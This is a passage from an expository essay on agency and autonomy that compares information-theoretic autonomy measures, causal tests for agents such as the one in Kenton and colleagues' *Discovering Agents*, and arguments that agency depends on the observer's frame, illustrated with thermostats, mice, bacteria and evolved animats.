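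### Whose model is it?

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Daniel Dennett sorts creatures by where they test their behaviour. *Darwinian* creatures have fixed responses, and natural selection removes those whose responses are bad. *Skinnerian* creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out different responses and repeat the ones that bring a reward. *Popperian* creatures test possible responses in an inner model and discard the worst before acting. Dennett named them after Karl Popper, who said that this lets our hypotheses die in our place.

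A Darwinian species comes to avoid a poisonous berry because the individuals that eat it leave fewer offspring. A Skinnerian animal nibbles a berry, feels ill and avoids them afterwards. A Popperian animal might see another animal fall ill after eating one, work out what would happen if it did the same, and never try one.

*E. coli* prepares for maltose as a Darwinian creature. The individual cell has learned nothing about the order of the sugars, and the laboratory strains lost the response through selection over many generations. In projective simulation, the simplest version of the door-guarding robot is Skinnerian. The searching chess program is Popperian, at least within a game. If the jays used the simple rule, they would not have to be Popperian, because they could apply an inherited habit to what they had learned about two compartments.

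A system can anticipate using a model it didn't acquire itself. Requiring otherwise runs into the same problem as judging selection by a system's history. An animal born with a sense of how heavy things fall could use it to foresee what would happen if it pushed a particular rock, even though the model came from its ancestors. It can also be hard to say where a model came from. *Probabilistic adaptation in changing microbial environments* notes that microbes can adapt to changing nutrients genetically over long periods or epigenetically over shorter ones, by altering how their genes are used and not the genes themselves. If a cell passes an epigenetic setting on to its daughters, they inherit a response that is neither an ancient adaptation nor something they learned.

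It matters more whether the system itself uses the model to work out what will happen in its present situation. The chess program does, although a programmer supplied its model. The bacterium has only an evolved link from lactose to the genes for maltose. The cell doesn't work out that maltose will arrive, so the link is at most a stored answer, like the rule for tumbling. If the expectations of the person who set a mousetrap don't count as the trap's own, the success of a cell's ancestors, which involved no expectations, shouldn't count as the cell's anticipation either.

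On this reading, the criterion excludes *E. coli*, as far as these experiments show, although it is consistent with the cell's preparation being useful and inherited for that reason. Biologists who follow Rosen will find this too strict. They can argue that stored and calculated answers differ only in degree, since even the predicting heater performs only one subtraction. That is true, but the subtraction lets the heater cope with an open window it has never met, while a bacterium that meets lactose in a flask without maltose makes the enzymes for maltose anyway.

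## Measuring whether an action originates in the system

Both the predicting heater and the bacterium contribute something to what they do next. Some researchers have tried to measure how much a system contributes to its own actions and how much its surroundings do. Most of them use information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study the transmission of messages.

### Uncertainty in bits

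Entropy measures how uncertain something is. If each possible outcome *x* has the probability *p*(*x*), the entropy in bits is:

*H*(*X*) = − (the sum of *p*(*x*) × log₂ *p*(*x*) over all outcomes)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

Learning one thing often makes another less uncertain, and mutual information is the size of that reduction. Suppose two colleagues take the same train to work. If one is late, the other probably is too, so an empty chair at one desk carries information about the other desk. But someone who already knows that the train was delayed learns nothing more from the first empty chair. Conditional mutual information is what *Y* tells someone about *X* when they already know *Z*:

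*I*(*X*; *Y* given *Z*) = *H*(*X* given *Z*) − *H*(*X* given *Y* and *Z*)

In the example, *X* and *Y* are the colleagues' arrivals and *Z* is the train. If only the train connects the arrivals, the result is zero.

### An autonomy measure and four small systems

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, tentatively proposed a measure that treats a system's environment like the train. It discounts everything the environment's history explains, and then asks how much the system's present state tells us about its next one. If *S*ₙ is the state of the system at step *n*, and *E* is the environment's recent history up to that step, then:

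autonomy = *H*(*S*ₙ₊₁ given *E*) − *H*(*S*ₙ₊₁ given *S*ₙ and *E*)

The first term is zero if the environment's history completely determines the next state. The second term is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the present state.

Four small systems show how the measure works. Each receives a 0 or a 1 at every step, chosen as if by a fair coin toss.

| System | What it does at each step | Autonomy, given the latest input | Autonomy, given the last two inputs |
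|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Stores the latest input | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Two-step delay line | Stores the latest input and keeps the one before it | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Coin flipper | Ignores the input and stores a new random bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Toggle | Changes its state if the input is 1 and keeps it if the input is 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The copier's next state is just the input, so someone who knows the input has no uncertainty for the present state to remove.

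The delay line has two cells. When a new input arrives, it goes into the first cell, and the bit that was there moves to the second. Someone who knows only the latest input can't tell what the second cell will contain, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the present state removes that uncertainty, so the delay line scores 1 bit of autonomy. But the bit in the second cell is the previous input, so an observer who knows both inputs learns nothing more from the present state, and the autonomy falls to zero.

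A delayed response can therefore look autonomous if the measure doesn't include enough of the environment's history. A recording played after a year would score zero only if the measure included a year of history. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009), a short report with the same title as the article, describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems. This relationship is awkward because the delay line has memory too, but it contains only what the environment put there.

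The toggle follows the XOR ("exclusive or") rule, so its next state is 1 if exactly one of its present state and the input is 1. A lamp with a push button works this way. Someone who knows that the button was just pressed, but not whether the lamp was on before, can't tell whether it is on now. Knowing about earlier presses doesn't help, because each press shows only that the lamp changed. Knowing whether the lamp was on before the last press would give them the answer, so the lamp gets 1 bit however many past inputs they know, unless they also know its initial state.

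The lamp scores 1 bit, the highest score possible for a system with only two states. Yet hardly anyone would call it an agent, because it doesn't compare alternatives or anticipate anything. A lamp that blinks on and off regardless of its input also scores 1 bit if the observer doesn't know which phase it is in. A high score is therefore not sufficient for agency.

### Randomness and memory

The coin flipper has as much entropy as the toggle, and the environment doesn't influence it. It scores zero because its present state doesn't influence its next state either. This is a strength of the measure, since a system can be free of outside control without controlling itself.

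Biehl and Polani, in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, define action so that it requires only the first of these. They consider worlds whose rules determine, perhaps only probabilistically, everything that happens. A pattern can't cause anything beyond what the rules produce. So they count a pattern as acting if a different pattern could have been in its place, in exactly the same surroundings, and gone on differently. No one could then have predicted from the surroundings alone what the pattern would do.

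Truly random events could count as actions on this approach, which Biehl and Polani find counterintuitive. They rely on other conditions, such as having a goal, to exclude these events. But they add that random numbers can be useful for reaching goals, as they were for the door-guarding robot, so it isn't clear that this will work.

The 2008 measure excludes random events only while they are happening. If the coin flipper gets a second cell that stores its previous result, one bit of its next state becomes predictable from its present state but not from any information about the environment. The measure therefore gives it 1 bit of autonomy for remembering a coin toss. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, similarly warns that including a long enough history of the environment may leave the measure capturing only noise from the system's own parts.

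No length of history is obviously right. A short history gives the system credit for stored inputs, while a very long one removes credit for everything it ever learned. Choosing this number for the formula therefore requires an answer to the earlier question of how much of the past counts as input.

### Joint causes

Bertschinger and colleagues knew that cases like the toggle were a problem. They said their measure works well if the system can't influence its environment and the two don't interact "synergetically", meaning that neither alone accounts for the effect. In the summary of an earlier version, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues mentioned only the first condition.

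With fair random inputs, neither the lamp's present state nor the button alone helps predict the lamp's next state, but together they determine it. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, separate the autonomy score into *unique* information, which is available only from the system's state, and *synergistic* information, which requires both the state and the environment. They suspect that autonomy has more to do with unique information. Counting only that part would reduce the toggle's score to zero, because its information is entirely synergistic. With their main method of calculating unique information, however, the delay line would still score 1 bit when the observer knows only the latest input.

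Discarding synergy would also discard some clear cases of agency. Suppose a host tosses a coin to decide whether to ask a guest "Do you want to stay?" or "Do you want to leave?" The guest is equally likely to want either, and she answers truthfully. Nobody could predict whether she will say yes from the question alone or from her wish alone, so her answer is synergistic in the same way as the lamp's next state, but it is still plainly her answer. Something other than the way the lamp's state combines with its input must therefore explain why the lamp is a poor example of an agent.

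*Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) introduces a rival measure, *G-autonomy*. It uses regression to measure how much a variable's own past improves predictions of its future, compared with predictions from outside variables. This is practical for recorded data, but the usual linear form would give the toggle a score of zero because it can't detect the toggle's rule. With fair random inputs, no weighted sum of the lamp's state and the button presses predicts the next state.

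### When the system changes its environment

A man writes his appointments in a diary and reads it every morning. Anyone who knows its contents can predict his day without knowing anything about his present state. If the diary counts as part of his environment, none of his planned actions count as originating in him under the 2008 measure, although he wrote every entry.

For a system that fully controls its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring the environment's history and using the plain mutual information between the system's present and next states. This would restore the credit to the man with the diary. But most systems are between the two extremes, with influence running both ways, so observers can't always tell whether a correlation came from the system or the environment. If they know how the parts interact, they can use a "causal" version of the measure,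 which depends on what happens when someone sets the states from outside instead of watching them. Even this version doesn't solve the problem of synergy, because a joint effect can't be credited to the system or the environment alone.

Ingel and colleagues tried the two original measures on programs that learned by trial and error. In one experiment, a program had to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols (2, 1, 1). They varied the probability that a symbol was hidden from the program, using values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and trained 30 programs at each setting. Beyond what the environment supplied, the program's own state added only a small part of the information about its next state when the pattern was usually visible, but most of it when the pattern was usually hidden.

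As the experimenters hid more of the pattern, the autonomy score rose as a share of the total information, as one would expect of a program that has to rely on its memory. In absolute terms the score fell, but the total fell even faster. Which programs count as more autonomous therefore depends on whether the score is divided by the total.

In another experiment, a program moved around a grid of 25 squares, looking for food that appeared in the corners. It gained 10 points for reaching the food and lost 1 for every move. Ingel and colleagues treated the corner it was heading for as its internal state. When the food rarely disappeared before the program could reach it, the best policy was to always go after it. By the end of training, the program did that, and the unique information from its state was zero, because the food's location was enough to predict where it would head next.

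By that standard, a program contributes less of its own as it gets better at reaching its goal. A hungry animal that always went straight to the nearest food would also score low, but it would be strange to deny that it acts, so a low score doesn't rule out agency. Ingel and colleagues suggest that if an agent influences its environment, as they take this program to do, its autonomy shows up in the information it shares with the environment. But then one needs to know whether the agent or the environment is in control before choosing a measure, and the measure was partly meant to determine that.

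### Tracing an action back to its causes

A measure of autonomy gives one number for a system's behaviour over a long period. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, asked instead what caused a particular movement at a particular time. They studied "animats", simulated creatures whose brains have at most eight parts (two sensors, two motors and four hidden units), each either on or off. The brains' connections and rules evolved by mutation and selection over 30,000 generations.

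An animat moves left or right along the bottom of a small grid while a block falls diagonally towards it. It has to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Each sensor detects only whether a block is directly above it, so the animat needs some memory even to tell which way the block is moving. Juel and colleagues ran 50 separate evolutions under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Sensors | Catch | Avoid | Runs in which animats reached at least 80% success |
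|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | Size 1 | Size 3 | 49 of 50 |
| Hard task | 2 | Sizes 1 and 4 | Sizes 2 and 3 | 48 of 50 |
| One sensor | 1 | Size 1 | Size 3 | 11 of 50 |

In this analysis, the cause of a motor's state is the combination of sensor and hidden-unit states one step earlier whose probability the motor's state raises most, compared with its probability if the link between them were cut. In one example, a motor was off because a sensor and a hidden unit had both been on. The strength of this cause was 1.415 bits, meaning that the motor's state made the combination about 2.7 times as probable. The other sensor was also connected to the motor but played no part in this movement, though it did in a later one, a difference that a wiring diagram alone would not have shown.

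Juel and colleagues divided each cause's strength between sensors and hidden units in proportion to how many of each it contained. In the example, the sensor and the hidden unit each got half. This division is rough, since one unit may matter much more than another. They then traced the causes of those causes, stopping after 15 steps or when only sensors remained.

A measure that looked back only one step would have trouble with delay lines. Suppose a sensor passes its state to a hidden unit, which passes it to a motor. The cause of the movement is entirely internal one step back but entirely external two steps back. Tracing the whole chain gives the right answer here without having to decide in advance how much history to include.

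As Juel and colleagues had expected, the chains were longer and stronger in the hard-task and one-sensor animats than in the baseline animats, because both groups needed more memory. But hidden units caused a larger share of movements only in the one-sensor animats. The hard-task animats relied more on both their hidden units and their sensors, so the share hardly changed. The one-sensor result comes mainly from the 11 successful runs, which may differ from the rest in other ways.

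A long causal chain doesn't guarantee agency, and neither does a high autonomy score. Applied to the push-button lamp, the method would find that the lamp is on because it was off and somebody pressed the button. It was off because of its state before that and whether somebody pressed the button then, and so on. The search would never reach a cause that lies entirely outside the lamp, so it would stop only at the limit of 15 steps. Philosophers also disagree about whether a cause of a cause is always a cause of the final effect, and Juel and colleagues leave the question open. They suggest that the degree to which an action's direct causes and the chain behind them lie inside the animat may indicate how autonomous it is, while the chain's length and complexity may reflect how much the animat's behaviour depends on context.

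### Comparing the measures

Albantakis, who had worked on the animats, later applied many of these measures to a single set of evolved brains. This time the task was to follow a path across a grid, where symbols showed whether to turn left or right. The meaning of the symbols stayed fixed in the easiest version but changed at random from trial to trial in the other two, so an animat had to work out what the symbols meant and remember it, or find a slower way to manage without them. Each version had 50 separate evolutions. The autonomy scores in the table take into account the last four steps of sensor input.

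| Turn symbols | Brains that completed every path | Typical autonomy score |
|---|---|---|
| Two, with fixed meanings | 50 of 50 | About 0 bits |
| Two, with changing meanings | 31 of 50 | About 1 bit |
| Four, with changing meanings | 16 of 50 | About 1 bit |

The extra bit probably represents what the animat had learned about the symbols. It counts as autonomy because the animat learned it more than four steps ago. Albantakis points out that it might disappear if the measure included more of the past. The animats had in effect become delay lines for this bit, although, unlike delay lines, they used it to find their way. She concludes that memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings and that a measure of autonomy shouldn't discount it altogether.

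The 97 successful brains varied greatly. In some, signals ran only forwards, apart from units that fed back into themselves, while in others the hidden units formed loops. Two brains in the hardest version of the task didn't use the turn symbols at all. Yet the autonomy scores within each version were almost the same, so they seem to have measured what the task required rather than how a particular brain did it.

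The causal version of the measure, which Albantakis calculated by setting the brains to every possible state, varied much more within each task. So did the share of each movement that came directly from hidden units. This share wasn't correlated with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. In one brain, for example, the hidden units contributed a great deal to the movements but did little to constrain their own next states, while another brain was closer to the reverse. "How much comes from within" therefore seems to cover several distinct properties.

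Albantakis prefers the causal measures and accepts that two systems with the same behaviour can therefore differ widely in autonomy. This agrees with the earlier conclusion about the chess program and the machine that plays identical moves from an enormous list. But the causal measures are hard to apply in practice, because one has to know how the system would behave from every possible state. A brain of eight on-off units has only 256 states, but one with 300 units would have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

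### Being shaped and shaping

The blinking lamp gets a good autonomy score because nothing influences it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that an agent must both influence and be influenced. The paper uses *plasticity* for an agent's capacity to be influenced by what it observes, and *empowerment*, a term from earlier work, for its capacity to influence what it will observe.

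Plasticity is the sum, over all steps, of how much information the observations so far provide about the next action beyond what the earlier actions provide. The blinking lamp and the coin flipper have no plasticity. Empowerment uses the same calculation in the other direction, from actions to observations. Since an agent's actions are the environment's inputs, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob are playing poker, Alice's capacity to influence Bob's bets equals Bob's capacity to be influenced by hers.

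Abel and colleagues also prove that plasticity and empowerment limit each other. The influence in both directions combined can't exceed the information that the observations and actions share. If an agent and its environment exchange one bit each way for ten rounds, the two influences can total at most ten bits. If the environment's influence on the agent accounts for all ten, the agent can't affect the environment.

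They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the light goes on and off at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse observes a lot that is new but controls none of it. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing from the light that it didn't already know from its own action. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control over the light and also learns something from it. The limit applies only within a given stretch of time, so an agent can be mostly plastic for a while and mostly empowered afterwards, like a cat that watches a mouse hole before it pounces.

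Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both greater than zero. They leave a full defence for later. One difficulty is that empowerment can mean either the influence of the system's actual policy or the greatest influence that any policy could have in the same position.

Suppose a doctor always chooses treatments by applying a fixed rule to her patients' test results. Anyone who knows the results and the rule can predict the treatment, so the treatment gives them no further information about how the patient will do. Her actual policy therefore has no empowerment, even if it saves lives. Her empowerment is high if it is calculated over all the treatments that someone in her position could have prescribed.

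But if one counts everything that could be in the same position, a telephone cable also qualifies as an agent. Its input influences its output, its output influences what people say into it next, and something else in its place could have changed the conversation by delivering different words. If one counts only actual policies, a perfect cable doesn't qualify, but a cable with a little random crackling does, because the crackling can make somebody ask the caller to repeat a sentence. This would classify the noisy cable as an agent but not the doctor.

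## Testing whether a system acts for the sake of effects

If the doctor found out that one of her drugs had begun to poison patients, she would stop prescribing it, but the cable would keep crackling however that affected the conversation. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this kind of difference to define agency in *Discovering Agents*. On their account, a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

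A firm that sets the most profitable price and a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe both do as well as possible at something, but only the firm does so because of the effects. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm knew it, the firm would probably charge a different price, whereas the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

### Causal graphs with mechanisms

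Kenton and colleagues use causal graphs to turn the definition into a procedure. A causal graph has a node for each variable, and an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second when the rest are held fixed. The change has to be an intervention from outside. A falling barometer often precedes rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make it rain, so there is no arrow from the barometer to the rain.

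An ordinary causal graph can show that a room's temperature depends on the heater, but not that this dependence could change. Kenton and colleagues therefore give every variable a second node, its mechanism, which represents the rule by which the variable depends on others. Someone who opens a window for an evening intervenes on the temperature, while someone who rewires the heater to cool the room intervenes on the temperature's mechanism.

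Researchers often assume that mechanisms don't respond to one another. For example, altitude affects air temperature by the same physical law in Peru and the Netherlands, although their altitudes are very different. Agents are an exception, because an agent's rule for acting changes when the rule connecting its actions to their results changes. The procedure therefore tests for arrows between mechanisms.

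### The mouse and the cheese

In the simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

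*p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance is only 0.30. The table shows what happens when experimenters change the ice, the cheese or both.

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
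| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

In the third row, the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way, so it should set off to the left in order to slide to the right. Each change has to last for many rounds so that the mouse can learn about it. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Change each node while holding the others fixed, and draw an arrow to every node that responds. The mouse's rule for choosing responds both to the ice and to where the cheese usually is.
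2. Find out what the mouse values for its own sake. If experimenters make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. Its position therefore matters to it only as a means to the cheese.
3. Make the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to the cheese as well, which shows that it had been adapting because of what its choice could achieve.
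4. Label the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as the goal of that decision.

The third step excludes things whose rules change for other reasons. A wooden door swells in damp weather and then responds differently to a push, but it would swell just as much if opening it had no effect on anything.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct graph under certain assumptions. One is that agents find the best policy after every change. Real mice may not, so a mouse that still goes right once the cheese has moved may be slow to learn. Another is that no two agents share a goal. If a person and a robot helper want exactly the same thing, the procedure treats them as a single agent.

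The procedure can also miss an agent whose policy works only through other people's reactions. Suppose a shop prosecutes every thief, even at a loss, because its reputation deters others. No single prosecution benefits the shop, so the procedure would classify prosecuting as something that just happens.

### A rewired thermostat

Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on below 20 degrees and off above 20, and someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. On a cold morning the thermostat turns it on and leaves it on as the room gets colder. A person working the switch by hand would soon notice and turn it off, but the thermostat never will. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent.

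They reach the opposite conclusion if the system includes the process that created the thermostat. If its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have made the thermostat turn it on when the room was too warm.

| System | Rule if the heater heats | Rule if the heater cools |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat alone | On below 20 degrees | On below 20 degrees |
| Thermostat with an informed designer | On below 20 degrees | On above 20 degrees |

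For most programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer adapts once training has ended. They consider it important that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. When something else selected a system's behavior in advance, they count that selector as part of the agent.

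However, the designer would pass the test alone, and including the thermostat adds no further adaptation. Even the rock would be part of an agent if a plumber had chosen it to fit the pipe. So the result for the larger system shows why the thermostat has its rule, but not that the thermostat acts.

The test's implications are less clear for evolution, which has no designer. The laboratory strains of *E. coli* stopped preparing for maltose once doing so no longer benefited them, so the lineage seems to meet the definition, although no individual cell adapted. Anyone who finds this absurd will have to add a condition, such as that the adaptation must happen within one individual.

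### Anticipation as a counterfactual

Kenton and colleagues write that an agent chooses an action because it "expects it" (their quotation marks) to lead to an outcome it finds desirable. Their test replaces the expectation with the counterfactual that the system would have acted differently if the action had led to something else and the system had been able to find this out. The test doesn't require looking for a prediction inside the system, as Rosen's definition would.

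A system can meet either standard without meeting the other. The controller that compares the temperatures it predicts with the heater on and off acts on a predictive model, but the model assumes that the heater warms the room by one degree an hour. If someone rewired the heater to cool, the controller would still turn it on in a cold room, so it would meet Rosen's standard but fail the test. The simplest door-guarding robot passes the test because it adapts when the arrows change their meaning, but it doesn't meet Rosen's standard because it has no predictive model.

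Whether a system passes the test depends on what counts as finding out that its action has a different effect. One can tell a person that the heater now cools the room, but to tell the controller, one would have to change a number in its memory from +1 to −1, after which it would leave the heater off in a cold room. It isn't clear whether this would inform the controller or turn it into a different one. If the information must arrive through the system's ordinary inputs, the controller fails, because its thermometer readings don't change that number.

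A system that could adapt to a very wide range of changes would need a model in at least one sense. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that does nearly as well as possible across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar result for agents that can pursue many new goals. Together, the results imply that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

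The 2024 proof recovers the causal model from the agent's policies, so it would work just as well for an agent that looked up the right response to every change in an enormous list. The proof therefore shows that the agent has the information a causal model would contain, but not that the agent uses this information to predict anything.

### Agents and devices

The test for adaptation requires someone to interfere with the system. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, instead ask what an observer can infer from behaviour alone. They think one can describe any physical system either as a device, using only an input-output rule, or as an agent, using a goal it pursues more or less competently. They then ask which description works better.

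A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than by a goal, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case, since "turn on the heat below 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. A neural network that plays the board game Go well without looking ahead is easier to describe by its goal, winning, than by its input-output rule, which is a huge list of numbers. Once trained, however, such a network would usually fail the test for adaptation. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, it would keep making moves that gain territory.

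Orseau and colleagues make the comparison exact with Bayes' rule. The observer begins by giving each kind of description a probability of 1/2. Let *G* be the probability that descriptions with goals assign to the observed actions, averaged over all the goals under consideration and weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. Let *D* be the corresponding average for input-output rules. Then:

probability that the system is an agent = *G* ÷ (*G* + *D*)

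In the experiments, a triangle moves around a simulated grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The only possible goals are to reach one of the balloons. Each input-output rule determines the move from what is in front of the triangle and which way it last moved, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules. Descriptions by goal and by input-output rule both allow for mistakes. The table gives −ln *D* and −ln *G*, so a lower number means a better prediction.

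| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then another, if agents can't change goals | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
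| The same path, if agents can change goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |

When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, the difference is 6.85. The path is therefore e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable under the goal as under the input-output rules, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 0.999.

Some of the other results depend heavily on which descriptions the observer considers. The triangle that changes direction is classified as a device or an agent depending on whether the observer allows agents to change their minds. The observer has no third option, so it gives the randomly moving triangle a 92% probability of being a device even though neither description predicts its movement well. Avoiding walls was not one of the four goals the observer considered. Orseau and colleagues admit it is tempting to say that the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but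 think this loses its appeal once one sees how simple the rule is.

Kenton and colleagues object that if a system makes only one choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already too short for mentioning a goal to simplify it. They also object that an observer who considers only what a system actually does may mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. For example, if the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as a mouse that always turns right, but moving the cheese would show which it is. Sometimes, though, an observer can only watch, as with a film of an animal that has since died.

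MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, combine elements of both approaches. They use causal graphs, but object that the earlier procedure needs someone to label the mechanisms by hand and gives only a yes or a no. Their score measures how much better the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a certain goal predicts its actions than the hypothesis that it acts at random. For a mouse that always knows where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time, the score is:

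0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. The score applies only to the conditions in which someone has observed the mouse, so it can't reliably distinguish a real goal from something that usually goes with it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might help.

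*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) bases its test on whether one can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs and a goal. This lets an observer look inside the system instead of comparing predictions, but more than one interpretation may be consistent.

### The argument for frame-dependence

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency depends on choices that someone has to make first. They call a set of such choices a reference frame. They start from the account of Barandiaran and colleagues, which they divide into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They then argue that each condition depends on a choice.

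One can usually draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings in several places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of their surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. Likewise, one could include the heater in the thermostat or leave it out.

Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables one considers, as Kenton and colleagues had already noted about their own procedure. In their example, someone draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are correct or incorrect. If the graph includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the graph leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if it leaves out the readings.

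It is too easy to attribute goals to systems. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. If all outcomes are equally good, any behaviour is optimal. To exclude such goals, one needs a further principle, such as preferring simpler explanations.

Whether a system adapts depends on whether we count any change in its behaviour or only a change in the rule it follows. Kenton and colleagues count only a change in the rule. A thermostat does different things at 15 and 25 degrees, but it always follows the same rule, so they wouldn't count this as adapting.

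Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is frame-dependent because it consists of these conditions. They acknowledge that they have neither a mathematical definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof. Their argument also has a gap, because a measurement that requires a frame may still give the same result in every frame. For example, measuring the speed of light in a vacuum requires a frame of reference, but the result is the same in every inertial frame. Similarly, a system might meet all four conditions in every reasonable frame, or fail one of them in every frame. Abel and colleagues claim only that the source of action depends on the frame in some "cases", which doesn't show that every system's agency varies.

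### Arbitrary or relative to a purpose

Abel and colleagues call these choices "arbitrary", but people usually have a reason to prefer one frame to another. A homeowner who wants to know whether the thermostat will cope with a rewired heater should leave the designer out. Someone who wonders why thermostats generally suit the heaters they control should include her. The two answers don't conflict, because they concern different systems. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply about boundaries and answer that their argument also relies on the other three conditions.

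One reply about goals is that some descriptions are much better than others. If a goal treats all outcomes as equally good, then every action is equally good too, so attributing this goal to a system doesn't help predict what it will do. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, every system has zero goal-directedness towards it. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. Choosing a frame also doesn't let anyone choose the result. If someone tests the thermostat alone, it will fail to adapt to the rewired heater, whatever result they hoped for.

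Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the measure depends on which of these goals someone specifies. They also doubt that examining a system's internals would help. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that other programs could not identify from the networks' weights which task each had learned.

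This experiment is weak evidence, because one could presumably identify each network's task by trying it on both. Experiments can also separate many of the mouse's possible goals, for example by offering it bread or a different cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that some ambiguity will remain, since no one can test every variation. But how well a model fits a system is still a fact about the model and the system. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the ranking of language models by goal-directedness stayed roughly the same across tasks, which is some evidence of stability.

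This dependence on purpose is more of a problem for someone who wants to know whether a thermostat is an agent regardless of purpose. They could look for answers that stay the same across frames. A woman adapts to changes in the effects of her actions whether or not one counts her glasses and diary as part of her. A rock that rolled into a pipe by itself doesn't adapt, however much of the hillside one includes. The thermostat's result changes when one includes its designer, so there is no single answer for it. The woman would fail if one drew the boundary around the nerves that make her knee jerk, but that would be a test of her reflex.

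## Goals, norms and the whole system as source of action

When a doctor's tap makes a woman's leg jump, her own nerves produce the movement, but it isn't her action. Several philosophers explain why without mentioning delay, selection or anticipation. They ask whether she guides the movement, whether it comes from her as a whole, and whether it serves a goal or norm of her own. Their accounts count as agents some simple creatures that the three-part criterion excludes, and some of the accounts exclude a chess program that meets the criterion.

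### Frankfurt on guidance

The standard account distinguishes actions from other movements by whether beliefs and desires caused them in the right way. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that the difference depends on whether the person guides the movement while it is happening, not on what caused it beforehand.

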